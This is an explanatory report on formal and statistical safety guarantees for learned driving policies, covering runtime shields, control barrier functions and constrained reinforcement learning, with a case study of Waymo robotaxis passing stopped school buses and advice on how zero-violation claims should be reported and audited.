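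The simplex architecture avoids the first problem. The learned policy drives as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple decision program hands control to a second controller, which carries out the proper response. Engineers then need to verify only the decision program and the second controller, however complex the policy is. For the second problem, Hasuo accepts partial coverage, letting the policy drive without a guarantee where no rule exists.

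### Shields that look ahead

The simplex architecture is one kind of shield, a component outside the policy that replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. Other shields use reachability analysis, which calculates every state the vehicle could reach from its current one.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies such a shield to a language model. The model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". For each action in turn, the shield calculates which positions the car could reach while performing it, and removes those that another vehicle might occupy at the same time. If no positions remain at some future step, the shield rejects the action. In one example, the model was given the command "drive faster" near a junction and ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first. The shield rejected this action because no positions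 remained after 2.4 seconds, and the car slowed down in its own lane.

The exact set of reachable positions is generally too hard to compute, so the shield uses a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, the action won't work, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that a safe path exists. The guarantee therefore depends on a fallback plan that takes the car to a state where it can safely remain indefinitely. The car gives up its verified fallback only for a new plan that has its own. If the check fails or the language model replies too late, the car carries out the fallback it already has. By induction, a car that starts with a safe fallback always has one.

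The result depends on whether the shield accounts for only the most likely movement of other vehicles or for all possible movements. The team tested both, and ran the check with and without three German traffic rules on following distance, unnecessary braking and speed. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, has no such shield. The ranges cover three simulated motorway settings, with 30 runs in each.

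| What the shield allows for | Runs without a collision | Time spent in fallback | Distance covered | Steps obeying all rules, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield (DiLu) | 53–93% | – | 95–117 m | 8–12 |
| Likely movements | 73–83% | 7% | 94–114 m | 11–15 |
| Likely movements, with rules | 97–100% | 25–26% | 68–84 m | 20 |
| All movements | 100% | 4–8% | 86–114 m | 13–17 |
| All movements, with rules | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m | 20–21 |

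Allowing for all movements eliminated collisions and only slightly reduced the distance driven. The guarantee covers collisions but not the rules, which the car follows where it can. Even when the check included the rules, the car broke at least one of them in about a third of the steps, and it broke the rule against unnecessary braking more often than the one on following distance. Most scenes began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it often had to brake hard at the start, which explains much of the time spent in fallback.

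As a sample, 90 runs without a collision would support an upper bound of only 3.3 per cent on the collision rate, or 9.5 per cent if repeated runs from the same start are counted as one. The proof supports a stronger claim, but it doesn't apply exactly to these runs because the simulator has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used hard braking in place of the fallback they had verified.

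A safety check is a shield only if it can reject every available plan when all of them are unsafe. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds safety penalties to a policy's training, then generates variations of the policy's planned path and chooses the one that scores as safest. On 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, this nearly halved the number of plans that scored zero for failures such as a collision or leaving the road, from 653 to 340. The method is easy to add to an existing policy, but it provides no guarantee, because the car still follows the least dangerous variation when all of them are dangerous.

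### Control barrier functions

A reachability shield checks a stretch of future driving in every cycle. A control barrier function instead checks a condition on the present moment.

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts by calculating a function V for each relative position and speed of two vehicles. V is the smallest safety margin over the next second if the car keeps the margin as large as it can and the other driver does the worst thing physically possible. If V is at least zero, the car has a way to avoid a collision during that second. The calculation covers about 41 million combinations and took three hours, but the car only has to look up the results.

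The shield then limits how quickly V may fall. In its simplest form, the condition is

rate of change of V ≥ −k × V

where k is a positive constant. If k is 1 per second, V may fall by 2 per second when it equals 2, but only by 0.1 per second when it equals 0.1. V can approach zero but never cross it. At each moment, the shield chooses the steering and acceleration that satisfy this condition against the worst behaviour of the other driver, while staying as close as possible to what the planner wanted.

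The team simulated a U-turn into oncoming traffic at quarter scale. The other drivers yielded, ignored the car or accelerated to contest the right of way. In 100 trials, the shielded car never collided and always completed the turn. A similar planner that was merely penalised for getting close to other vehicles collided in 10 per cent of trials. A conventional optimising planner also had no collisions but never completed the turn.

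Two details of the method weaken the guarantee. Each V covers one other vehicle, and two vehicles together may leave no action that satisfies both conditions. In that case the shield heavily penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and picks the action that breaks the conditions least. The car still gets a command, but the proof no longer applies. V also covers only the next second, so it can be positive when a collision is already unavoidable but more than a second away.

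### Proofs about exact sets, cars with estimates

V is practical to calculate for the U-turn because only five numbers are needed to describe the two vehicles. Describing a busy street takes far more numbers, so researchers often estimate the safe set with a neural network.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave an existing policy unchanged and add a second network that corrects its output. They define the feasible set as the states from which the original policy would drive safely forever, and the recoverable set as other states from which some sequence of actions leads safely back to the feasible set. The second network corrects the policy only in the recoverable set.

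The proof shows that the car stays free of collisions as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. Much of this is true by definition, since a disturbance counts as recoverable only if a safe way back exists. The substantial part of the theorem is that the method finds the fastest safe way back.

The proof requires the exact feasible and recoverable sets, but the car uses two networks that estimate them. The car starts correcting when the feasibility score falls below 0.3 and the recoverability score is at least 0.1. The feasibility network learned from simulated drives of limited length, so feasibility, which should hold for ever, was checked only until each recording ended.

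The original policy crashed or left the road in 244 of 1,708 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The corrected policy drove safely in 117 of those 244 but failed in 13 of the 1,464 scenes that the original had handled safely, so it failed in 140 scenes overall, or 8.2 per cent. With exact sets, the correction would activate only when the original policy was eventually going to fail, so most of the 13 new failures probably come from errors in the estimates. Some of the 127 scenes where both policies failed may have been impossible to drive safely, and in others the method may have missed a safe option.

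This is still much better than ordinary retraining. Guan and Li retrained the whole policy by reinforcement learning on the same kind of unsafe scenes. Retraining repaired 45.5 per cent of them, slightly fewer than the 48.0 per cent repaired by the correction, and the retrained policy remained safe in only 59.5 per cent of the scenes that had been safe before. But the evidence that the corrected policy is safe is still a count of its failures, as it would be for any other policy.

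### Training inside the shield

A shield can also operate during training, so that the policy never tries an action that breaks the rules. Researchers had already trained driving policies inside shields, but most provably safe methods only kept a system out of unsafe states. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) were the first to train a policy for ships that provably follows the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which they expressed in temporal logic. In each situation, a program identifies which actions comply, and the policy can choose only among those. The method of Dagda and colleagues only lowers the reward for actions that break a rule.

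The team trained three policies, each ten times. The first learned about the rules only through a penalty for collisions, the second had a reward for following the rules, and the third trained inside the shield. The team tested all three on 600 simulated encounters between two ships.

| Policy | Reached its goal | Collisions | Violations per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
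| Reward for following rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Trained inside the shield | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| No rules, shield added afterwards | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reward, shield added afterwards | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding compliance hardly reduced the violations, while the shield eliminated them. The success rate halved when the shield was added only after training, probably because the shield led the ships into situations they had rarely met in training. On 49 encounters from real shipping data, which were easier, adding the shield after training lowered the success rate by only about 2 to 5 percentage points.

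The ship had no rule violations and no collisions, but only its compliance with the encounter rules is proven, through the shield. The absence of collisions is an observation, because the emergency controller prevents them only as far as possible.

The proof also assumes open sea without fixed obstacles, exactly two motor vessels, perfect knowledge of the other ship's state, and a starting situation in which no avoidance rule applies yet. It covers only two ships because with three, a ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away from another, and the sea rules don't specify which duty takes priority. Compliance in such cases can't be proved until a regulator sets the priority.

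### Limits on the average and guarantees with a probability

Constrained reinforcement learning provides something weaker than a formal guarantee. It maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff applied it to motorway driving in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, with a cost of 1 for every moment at which the car breaks a rule. A limit on the average permits serious violations as long as they are rare. If nine drives in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 50, the average is 5, which is within the paper's limit of 7.5.

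To reduce this problem, they limited the average cost of the worst drives instead. If costs follow a normal distribution, the average over the worst half is

mean + 0.8 × standard deviation

A policy with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 then has a cost of 7.4, which is just within the limit of 7.5, even though it still breaks rules regularly. Training with a limit of zero, which would allow no violations, did not converge. With the limit of 7.5, the trained policies obeyed all three rules in 89 to 91 per cent of tests, more often than the recorded human drivers, and collided in 1.8 to 3.0 per cent. These are good results for a learning method, but they show that a constraint in training can fall far short of guaranteeing that a policy obeys the rules on the road.

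A statistical guarantee limits the probability of a violation, as the upper confidence bound on a clean test does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers another kind, which shields can provide. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. A shield in such a model can in principle block every action that would raise the chance of a violation above a chosen level.

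The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on the period its probability covers. Suppose a shield allows a 0.1 per cent risk of a violation at each decision. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute, and if it took that risk independently every time, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the model predicts, the real risk may be about ten times the stated one.

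A developer can also use conformal prediction to derive a statistical guarantee from recorded errors. Suppose a program predicts where pedestrians will be in one second, and the developer measures its error for 999 of them. If the developer draws a circle around the next prediction with a radius equal to the 990th smallest error, the circle will contain the pedestrian with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This assumes that the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the 999, but it requires no model of how people walk. The 99 per cent is an average, however, so if most recordings are from daytime, the circle may fail much more often at night.

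### Testing the premises

The first premise of all these proofs is that the car has accurate information about its surroundings. Engineers can allow for small errors by adding a margin. In the RSS example, suppose the sensors may overestimate the gap by 2 metres and the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s. The car ahead might then stop within 12.25 metres, so the car should keep a measured gap of 39.75 − 12.25 + 2 = 29.5 metres instead of 25.7. A margin does not help if the sensors miss a vehicle entirely. The demonstrations described here avoid this problem because the simulated cars of Lin and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues received the positions of other vehicles from the simulator, and Krasowski and Althoff assume that measurements have no error.

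A formal guarantee also depends on its model of other road users. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) gives a proof for a system in which a central program assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road. If the stretches don't overlap and every vehicle stays inside its own, no two vehicles collide, and the program can then assign new stretches that don't overlap either. The proof works for any kind of controller, as long as the vehicles and the program follow these rules. On a public road, nobody assigns the space, and human drivers haven't agreed to stay within assigned stretches.

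RSS replaces the contract with principles of responsible driving, such as not cutting in recklessly. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a car surrounded by others can't avoid a collision if they close in. The theorem therefore means only that a car following RSS won't cause a collision in the scenarios covered. The car may still be in one if somebody else drives badly.

There may be no satisfactory model of pedestrian behaviour. Suppose a car approaches someone at the kerb who could step into its path within 0.5 seconds. The car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h it needs 8.5 metres to stop, and it travels 4.2 metres in the time the pedestrian takes to reach its path. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is between 4.2 and 8.5 metres away, the car can neither stop in time nor pass before the pedestrian is in its path. At 5 km/h, this danger zone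 shrinks to 12 centimetres. If the model allows any pedestrian to step out at any time, the car must therefore drive at walking pace beside every pavement. Assuming that pedestrians stay on the pavement allows normal speeds, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a child who runs out.

The vehicle may not perform as the proof assumes. If the brakes in the RSS example deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car needs 50.4 metres to stop, and the gap should have been 36.4 metres. Slow computation has a similar effect, because it uses up the response time. Yang and colleagues' planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds but took an average of 0.78 seconds to compute each one. This delay doesn't matter in a simulation that pauses until the computation finishes. They expect to speed up the planner by running more of the calculation in parallel.

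The list of rules can be incomplete or wrong. A proof that a car never hits the vehicle ahead doesn't cover crossings or red lights. A proof also doesn't correct mistakes in the formula. For example, a car proven to satisfy the "stop once" version of the school bus rule could still drive past the children.

Finally, the proof and the code must both be correct. Hasuo noted in 2022 that the existing proofs for RSS rules were handwritten, and that errors were easy to imagine in complex scenarios. He recommended proof assistants, in which a computer checks every step. This confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the program in the car matches the theorem. For example, the guarantee doesn't apply to a shield that reads kilometres per hour as metres per second.

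### Too narrow or too cautious

Given these premises, critics can object that formal guarantees exist mostly where driving is easy to describe. The proofs cover two ships on an empty sea or two cars in one lane. Learned policies are attractive because they can handle scenes that nobody knows how to describe, but the proofs don't cover those scenes. A developer might also advertise a narrow theorem as though it covered the whole car.

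Widening the assumptions tends to make the car more cautious. With the values used above, RSS requires a gap of 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds, at 30 m/s. On a busy motorway other drivers will move into a gap that long, and the car must then brake to restore it. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, adding the traffic rules to the shield reduced the distance covered by 16 to 27 per cent. Passengers may find this caution annoying, and a driver behind may not expect the braking.

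Defenders can answer that some of this caution comes from crude methods. The ships that trained inside their shield reached their goals about as often as those without one, and the car lost little distance under the motorway shield when the shield checked only for collisions. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which permits smaller gaps. On narrowness, defenders can say that a rule proved for one scenario stays proved, so coverage can grow over time, and that a car can use the rules that exist while its policy handles the rest. This argument seems right for motorways, where a few scenarios account for most driving, but it is less convincing for city streets, where the hard part is detecting people and predicting what they will do.

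A guarantee also makes testing easier, because developers can test each premise separately, which is simpler than testing the whole car. If the proof is correct, the car can break the rule only when a premise fails. Suppose that in 100,000 occupied crossings the detector misses a pedestrian at 10, a pedestrian moves in a way the model excludes at 5, and the brakes underperform at 1. The car then fails to yield at no more than 16 crossings. A developer can measure the brakes on a track and the detector on recorded footage. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 10 pedestrians in 100,000 still takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, and the total of 16 excludes failures caused by any premise that nobody listed.

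## A case from the road: robotaxis and stopped school buses

In 2025 Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off, even though an onboard layer checks each trajectory. The case is unusually well documented because many of the buses carry cameras and US regulators publish much of their correspondence.

### The first federal inquiry

On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into Waymo after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street to the right of a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued down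 the other side past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo replied that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. The company told Insurance Journal (2025) that it had already improved how its cars stop for school buses and that more updates would follow. If the signals really weren't visible from the car, a checker using the car's own cameras might not have recorded the event.

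There had been earlier incidents. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 between the start of the school year in August and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. In a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to a Reuters report copied in the AI Incident Database.

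Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and would file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

### The recall

The recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

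In rulebook terms, the rule against blocking a bus had overridden the more important rule to stay stopped for it. The fix reversed that order. A change to the prediction software had made the existing features cause violations, so a clean test of the July version would have been no evidence about the September version.

This explanation doesn't cover every incident, because Atlanta's first case came in May, three months before the release.

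Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It assured Austin on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that. These are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (KSAT, 2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area".

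### Violations after the fix

Another Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after the whole fleet had received the fix. By mid-January the school district's total of such incidents had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reports 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

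Austin's figures show that the cars were still breaking the rule, but the counts are too small to show whether the fix helped. About eight weeks passed between the letter and the count of 24, and holidays closed the schools for perhaps three of them. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, five school weeks would average 7.5, and the district recorded five. If the fix had changed nothing, a count of five or fewer would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

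The violation on 12 January had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In clear, dry daylight, an empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction to the bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

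The recall had changed how the car weighs blocking a bus against staying stopped, but that change could not prevent a person from giving the car a wrong answer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

A developer that counted only its driving policy's own decisions could leave this violation out, but the danger to a child would be the same, so a claim about a car on the road has to cover the people who advise the car. The "stop once" version of the school bus rule might also have missed this violation.

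### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo had finished installing the recall fix, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the recall failed, but will assess whether the fix worked and look for the causes of the later incidents.

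Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential, but the word "most" in the title gives some indication of it. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by 20 November 2025, nearly all of them before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count includes those, it must also include about as many later ones. But the two districts' published totals had risen by only about eight by late January. Either many more violations followed, or NHTSA knows of some that the districts did not publish, or NHTSA left out some of the early ones.

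The fix may have made violations rarer even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to about 0.9. NHTSA's statement shows only that the fix didn't end the violations.

### No citations since March

Waymo said in response to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This refers to citations (traffic tickets) rather than violations. The statement also implies that the cars were still receiving citations until about March, some four months after the fix.

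FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that every school bus in Austin has several cameras, and that the system automatically sends footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol. Someone then has to confirm the violation and issue the citation. Where buses have no cameras, a citation usually requires a police officer nearby or a witness who reports the car.

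Waymo's recall report describes a violation that the company found through its own monitoring and for which nobody issued a citation. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it while the stop arm was still out.

The available figures suggest that perhaps half of violations, or fewer, lead to citations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, and the two school districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin, which had recorded 24 violations by mid-January. Both ratios are rough because the counts cover different dates and Waymo's 12 citations relate to only one cause. They also omit unrecorded violations, so the true share is probably lower.

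School holidays reduce the exposure. There are about 32 weeks between the end of March and 9 November, and the summer holiday takes up about ten of them, which leaves 22 school weeks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 22, or 0.14 citations per school week. The bound on violations depends on the share that lead to a citation:

| Share of violations cited | Violations a week still possible | In a 36-week school year |
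|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 5 |
| Half | 0.27 | 10 |
| A third | 0.41 | 15 |
| A tenth | 1.4 | 49 |

If the share were one in ten, the clean record would be compatible with almost as many violations as Austin alone recorded in autumn 2025.

Waymo counted from its last citation. Restarting a count can make a bound invalid if the company waits for a long enough clean run before making its claim. Waymo instead made its statement in response to the regulator's announcement, so counting from the last citation doesn't invalidate the bound.

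The record is also good evidence that Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than they did in autumn 2025, which is a much weaker claim than that they never do. If Austin's old rate had continued, the city would have had about 33 violations in those 22 school weeks, and about 11 citations if a third of violations led to one. The chance of no citations would then be less than 1 in 50,000. The rate of violations has almost certainly fallen, unless enforcement has weakened or fewer of the cars drive near schools.

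Almost all of the clean record comes from earlier versions of the software than the one now on the road. Waymo began another update on 16 June 2026 after a recall over construction zones, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026). It completed a further one on 6 November, three days before the statement, to improve how the cars respond to officers directing traffic (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). These updates were not about school buses, but the change to prediction that caused the 2025 defect was not about them either.

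### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers may be true, since people often pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus that the Waymo car passed. Three of them went by after the Waymo car had stopped but before it sent its question, and another followed it past the bus. But in the incident that Austin's lawyers described, a Waymo car drove on through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped.

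Neither incident gives a rate for human drivers. The NTSB counted the vehicles that passed but not those that stopped, and it chose the incident because a Waymo car was involved. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed rates at which human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include those rates or Waymo's own rate for comparison.

Waymo also points out that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. But none of the violations caused by the recalled defect led to a collision, so a crash rate doesn't include them. (In a separate case, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and NHTSA is investigating that too.)

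The cameras on Austin's buses could provide a fair comparison, because they film human drivers and robotaxis at the same stops. Reviewers could count every vehicle that meets a stopped bus with a clear path ahead, and work out what share of each group drives past. They should leave out vehicles stuck behind another stopped car, which can't easily pass the bus. If 1 per cent of human drivers passed, and Waymo's cars met 299 stopped buses without passing one, that would show at 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate was lower.

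### The data that would give a rate

Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If every one of those buses were stopped with its stop arm out, the company could collect the 299 encounters it needs within days. But Waymo's figure might include moving buses, or parked ones with their stop arms folded in, which don't test the rule.

In its information request, NHTSA asks for most of the data needed to measure a violation rate. It asks how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, which gives the exposure. For each incident, it asks for the software version, when the car requested remote assistance and whether there was a citation. The request also covers more than cited incidents, because NHTSA's definition of the behaviour includes passing a bus whose stop arm is just starting to extend.

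The request covers only incidents Waymo knows about, so someone would still have to estimate how many it has missed. In districts with bus cameras, they could do this by comparing the cars' recordings with those from the buses.

If the cars had met 2,000 stopped buses in each of the 22 school weeks and a reliable checker had found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3 ÷ 44,000, or about 1 in 15,000 encounters. This would be far stronger evidence than the absence of citations, but the fleet could still commit a violation about every seven school weeks.

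Waymo probably has much of this data already. According to the recall report, its engineers found the defect in October 2025 while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. To identify an increase, they must have had an earlier rate for comparison. That rate was presumably above zero, since Atlanta had recorded violations from May.

### Who found the failures, and how to test a fix

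Waymo's monitoring caught at least one violation that brought no citation, and its engineers traced the cause within weeks. But the public learned of the problem from outsiders. A media report prompted the federal inquiry, and school districts supplied the counts that contradicted Waymo's assurances. Both districts had video evidence, so Waymo's safety record in cities without bus cameras may look better partly because fewer people can check it.

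Each assurance that the problem was fixed was a claim about future driving and needed its own test. Waymo decided on the fix on 30 October and began installing it six days later, after validation that the recall report calls successful but doesn't describe. Waymo could have recreated the recorded encounters in simulation and checked that the new software stayed stopped. Such a test can show that a known defect is gone, but it would not have revealed the remote assistant's mistake or whatever caused the first Atlanta incident.

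Evidence from the road takes longer. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have needed two school weeks without a violation to show any improvement at 95 per cent confidence, and many more to show that violations had become rare. The district's demand that Waymo keep its cars away during school travel hours would have protected children in the meantime, but it would also have removed the encounters with stopped school buses that could provide this evidence.

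Staged tests with empty buses avoid that problem, but they would have to be long. Suppose two cars each met a bus every two minutes for four hours and always stayed stopped. Those 240 encounters without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate as high as 1.2 per cent, which is about 25 violations a week for a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week.

Waymo has had similar trouble with construction zones. It restricted freeway driving in spring 2026, began installing an update on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. In mid-November, California barred its cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall, because its cars could still enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. As of 20 November, it was still working on the fix.

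## How a zero should be reported and checked

A good report of zero violations lets an outsider calculate the upper confidence bound and look for mistakes without the developer's help. Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March doesn't allow this, because it leaves out how many stopped school buses its cars met and what share of violations lead to a citation.

### What the report must contain

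| Item | What to state | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The exact condition, when it applies and every exception | "Stops for school buses" also fits a car that stops for three seconds and then drives past the children |
| Checker | What it is, its sensitivity and false alarms on this rule, and whether it also trained the policy | A violation that the checker misses looks like a pass |
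| Exposure | The number of independent occasions, and how the developer grouped frames into them | The bound depends on occasions, not on frames or miles |
| Choice of scenarios | Who chose them and how, and how many policies and rules the developer tried | Easy scenes, or the best of ten policies, make the result look better than it is |
| Result | All violations, including excused ones, and the bound with its confidence level | A bare zero is the same after 20 occasions as after 20,000 |
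| Task completion | How often the car arrived, got stuck or crashed | A car that never reaches the crossing never fails to yield there |
| Version | The policy, controller, shield and maps, and the instructions to remote staff | The evidence applies only to the system that drove |
| Exclusions | Every run left out, the reason, and the result with those runs put back | The developer may have left out the failures |

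Exclusions can change the result more than anything else in the table. Suppose a car yielded at all 600 occupied crossings counted in a test, but the developer excluded 12 others because the pedestrian "behaved unrealistically". The upper bound on the failure rate for 0 in 600 is 0.5 per cent. If the car failed to yield at all 12, the result is 12 in 612 and the bound is about 3.2 per cent. The developer may be right about the pedestrians, but readers can judge that only if they know about the 12 crossings and can watch recordings of them.

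The developer should settle most of these items before the test and give a dated copy to someone else. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the developer chose the rule, the exclusions or the stopping point after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. The checker's sensitivity is an exception, because the developer has to measure it on driving by the final policy.

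### The Highway Code result, rewritten

The abstract by Dagda and colleagues reports "zero observed violations of the encoded road-user-priority check in the evaluated samples". This is careful wording. It limits the claim to what the team observed, to the check as they wrote it and to the images they tested. But a reader still can't calculate a bound from it. Here is a fuller version, with the missing parts in bold:

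> The team trained a policy three times with Dr. GRPO, from one shared starting point, and tested it on about 3,600 recorded CARLA images, selected so that each rule would apply in enough of them. The average rate of priority violations was 0.00 per cent; **the count for each run is missing**. A violation was recorded if the policy's action did not begin to slow the car when a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged any of these: a pedestrian crossing or waiting to cross a road that the car was turning into or out of; a pedestrian at a zebra crossing; a pedestrian or cyclist at a parallel crossing; or a pedestrian at a light-controlled crossing while the car faced a red light. **The numbers of images and encounters in which the check applied are unstated**, so **the upper bound on the violation rate is unknown**. The same checks supplied the training reward, and **their sensitivity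 is unknown**. Because the test was open-loop, **it is unknown whether the car would have given way or completed its route**. The team removed repeated frames of a stationary car; **any other exclusions are unstated**.

The exact list of situations matters because it leaves some road users out. It doesn't include a pedestrian who crosses a street away from any crossing, or a turning car that cuts off a cyclist riding straight ahead, although Rule H3 of the Highway Code covers the second case.

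The three runs shared a starting point and differed only in the order of the training data and the random variation of the actions, so they don't show what would happen if someone also repeated the imitation stage.

Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. A spreadsheet with about 3,600 rows per run, one for each image, could list the drive the image came from, whether each rule applied and what the checker decided. It would show how often each rule applied, and would probably also explain why the paper gives two different violation rates for following distance. The simulator's records would show how often the vision-language model missed a pedestrian. If the rule applied in 40 separate encounters, for example, and the checker caught 90 per cent of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 8 per cent.

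### How an outsider can check

Running the released checker again on the released logs reveals counting mistakes. Running the released policy again on the same scenes shows whether the logs are genuine, and retraining the policy from scratch shows whether the method works again or the first run was lucky. Dagda and colleagues announce no release of code, logs or trained models, so an outsider would have to rebuild the system from its description. This would require only modest computing power, since the team trained a fairly small model on a single consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

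None of these reruns would reveal a violation that the checker misses every time. To find one, the outsider needs an independent second checker, which could also apply a stricter rule. A car at 50 km/h, 30 metres from an occupied crossing, must slow by at least 3.2 m/s² on average to stop in time, so the second checker could fail any action that slows the car less than that. This would be informative here because Dagda and colleagues class some of their policy's actions as braking but describe outputs only for throttle and steering, so it isn't clear how hard the policy can brake.

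Hidden scenarios guard against a policy that has learned the test. An independent body keeps the scenarios secret, runs the developer's policy on them and returns only the totals. It must also limit the number of attempts, since a developer who submits ten versions has ten chances to pass by luck.

The last check is for people to watch a random sample of the encounters the checker passed, which gives a bound on the violation rate that doesn't rely on the checker. Suppose a developer reports no violations in 10,000 encounters, and auditors watch 300 of them and find none. If the auditors miss nothing, the violation rate is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The developer's own bound is 0.03 per cent, which the audit alone can't confirm without about 10,000 reviews. Supporting that bound with fewer reviews also requires planting violations to measure how many the checker catches. If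 the auditors find 3 violations in the 300, the best estimate is that the checker missed about 100 in the full 10,000.

The auditors must choose the sample themselves, from logs that the developer can no longer change without being detected. The developer can easily make changes detectable by publishing a hash of the logs before the audit. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. The hash can't show that the logs were complete. For cars on public roads, checking completeness requires a separate record, such as the footage from Austin's school buses.

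### After an update

An update voids the earlier evidence if it could change how the car behaves when the rule applies. Retraining the network voids it because retraining can alter the output for any scene. Changing what remote assistants may tell the car also voids it, as does installing new cameras, maps or prediction software. Waymo's school bus defect, for example, came from a change to prediction. The evidence still holds after a change such as a new colour scheme on the passenger screen, provided the driving software is identical.

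Evidence can also go out of date when the law changes, even if the software doesn't. If a state starts to protect people waiting at the kerb as well as those on the crossing, a record of zero violations under the old law doesn't show that the policy complies with the new one.

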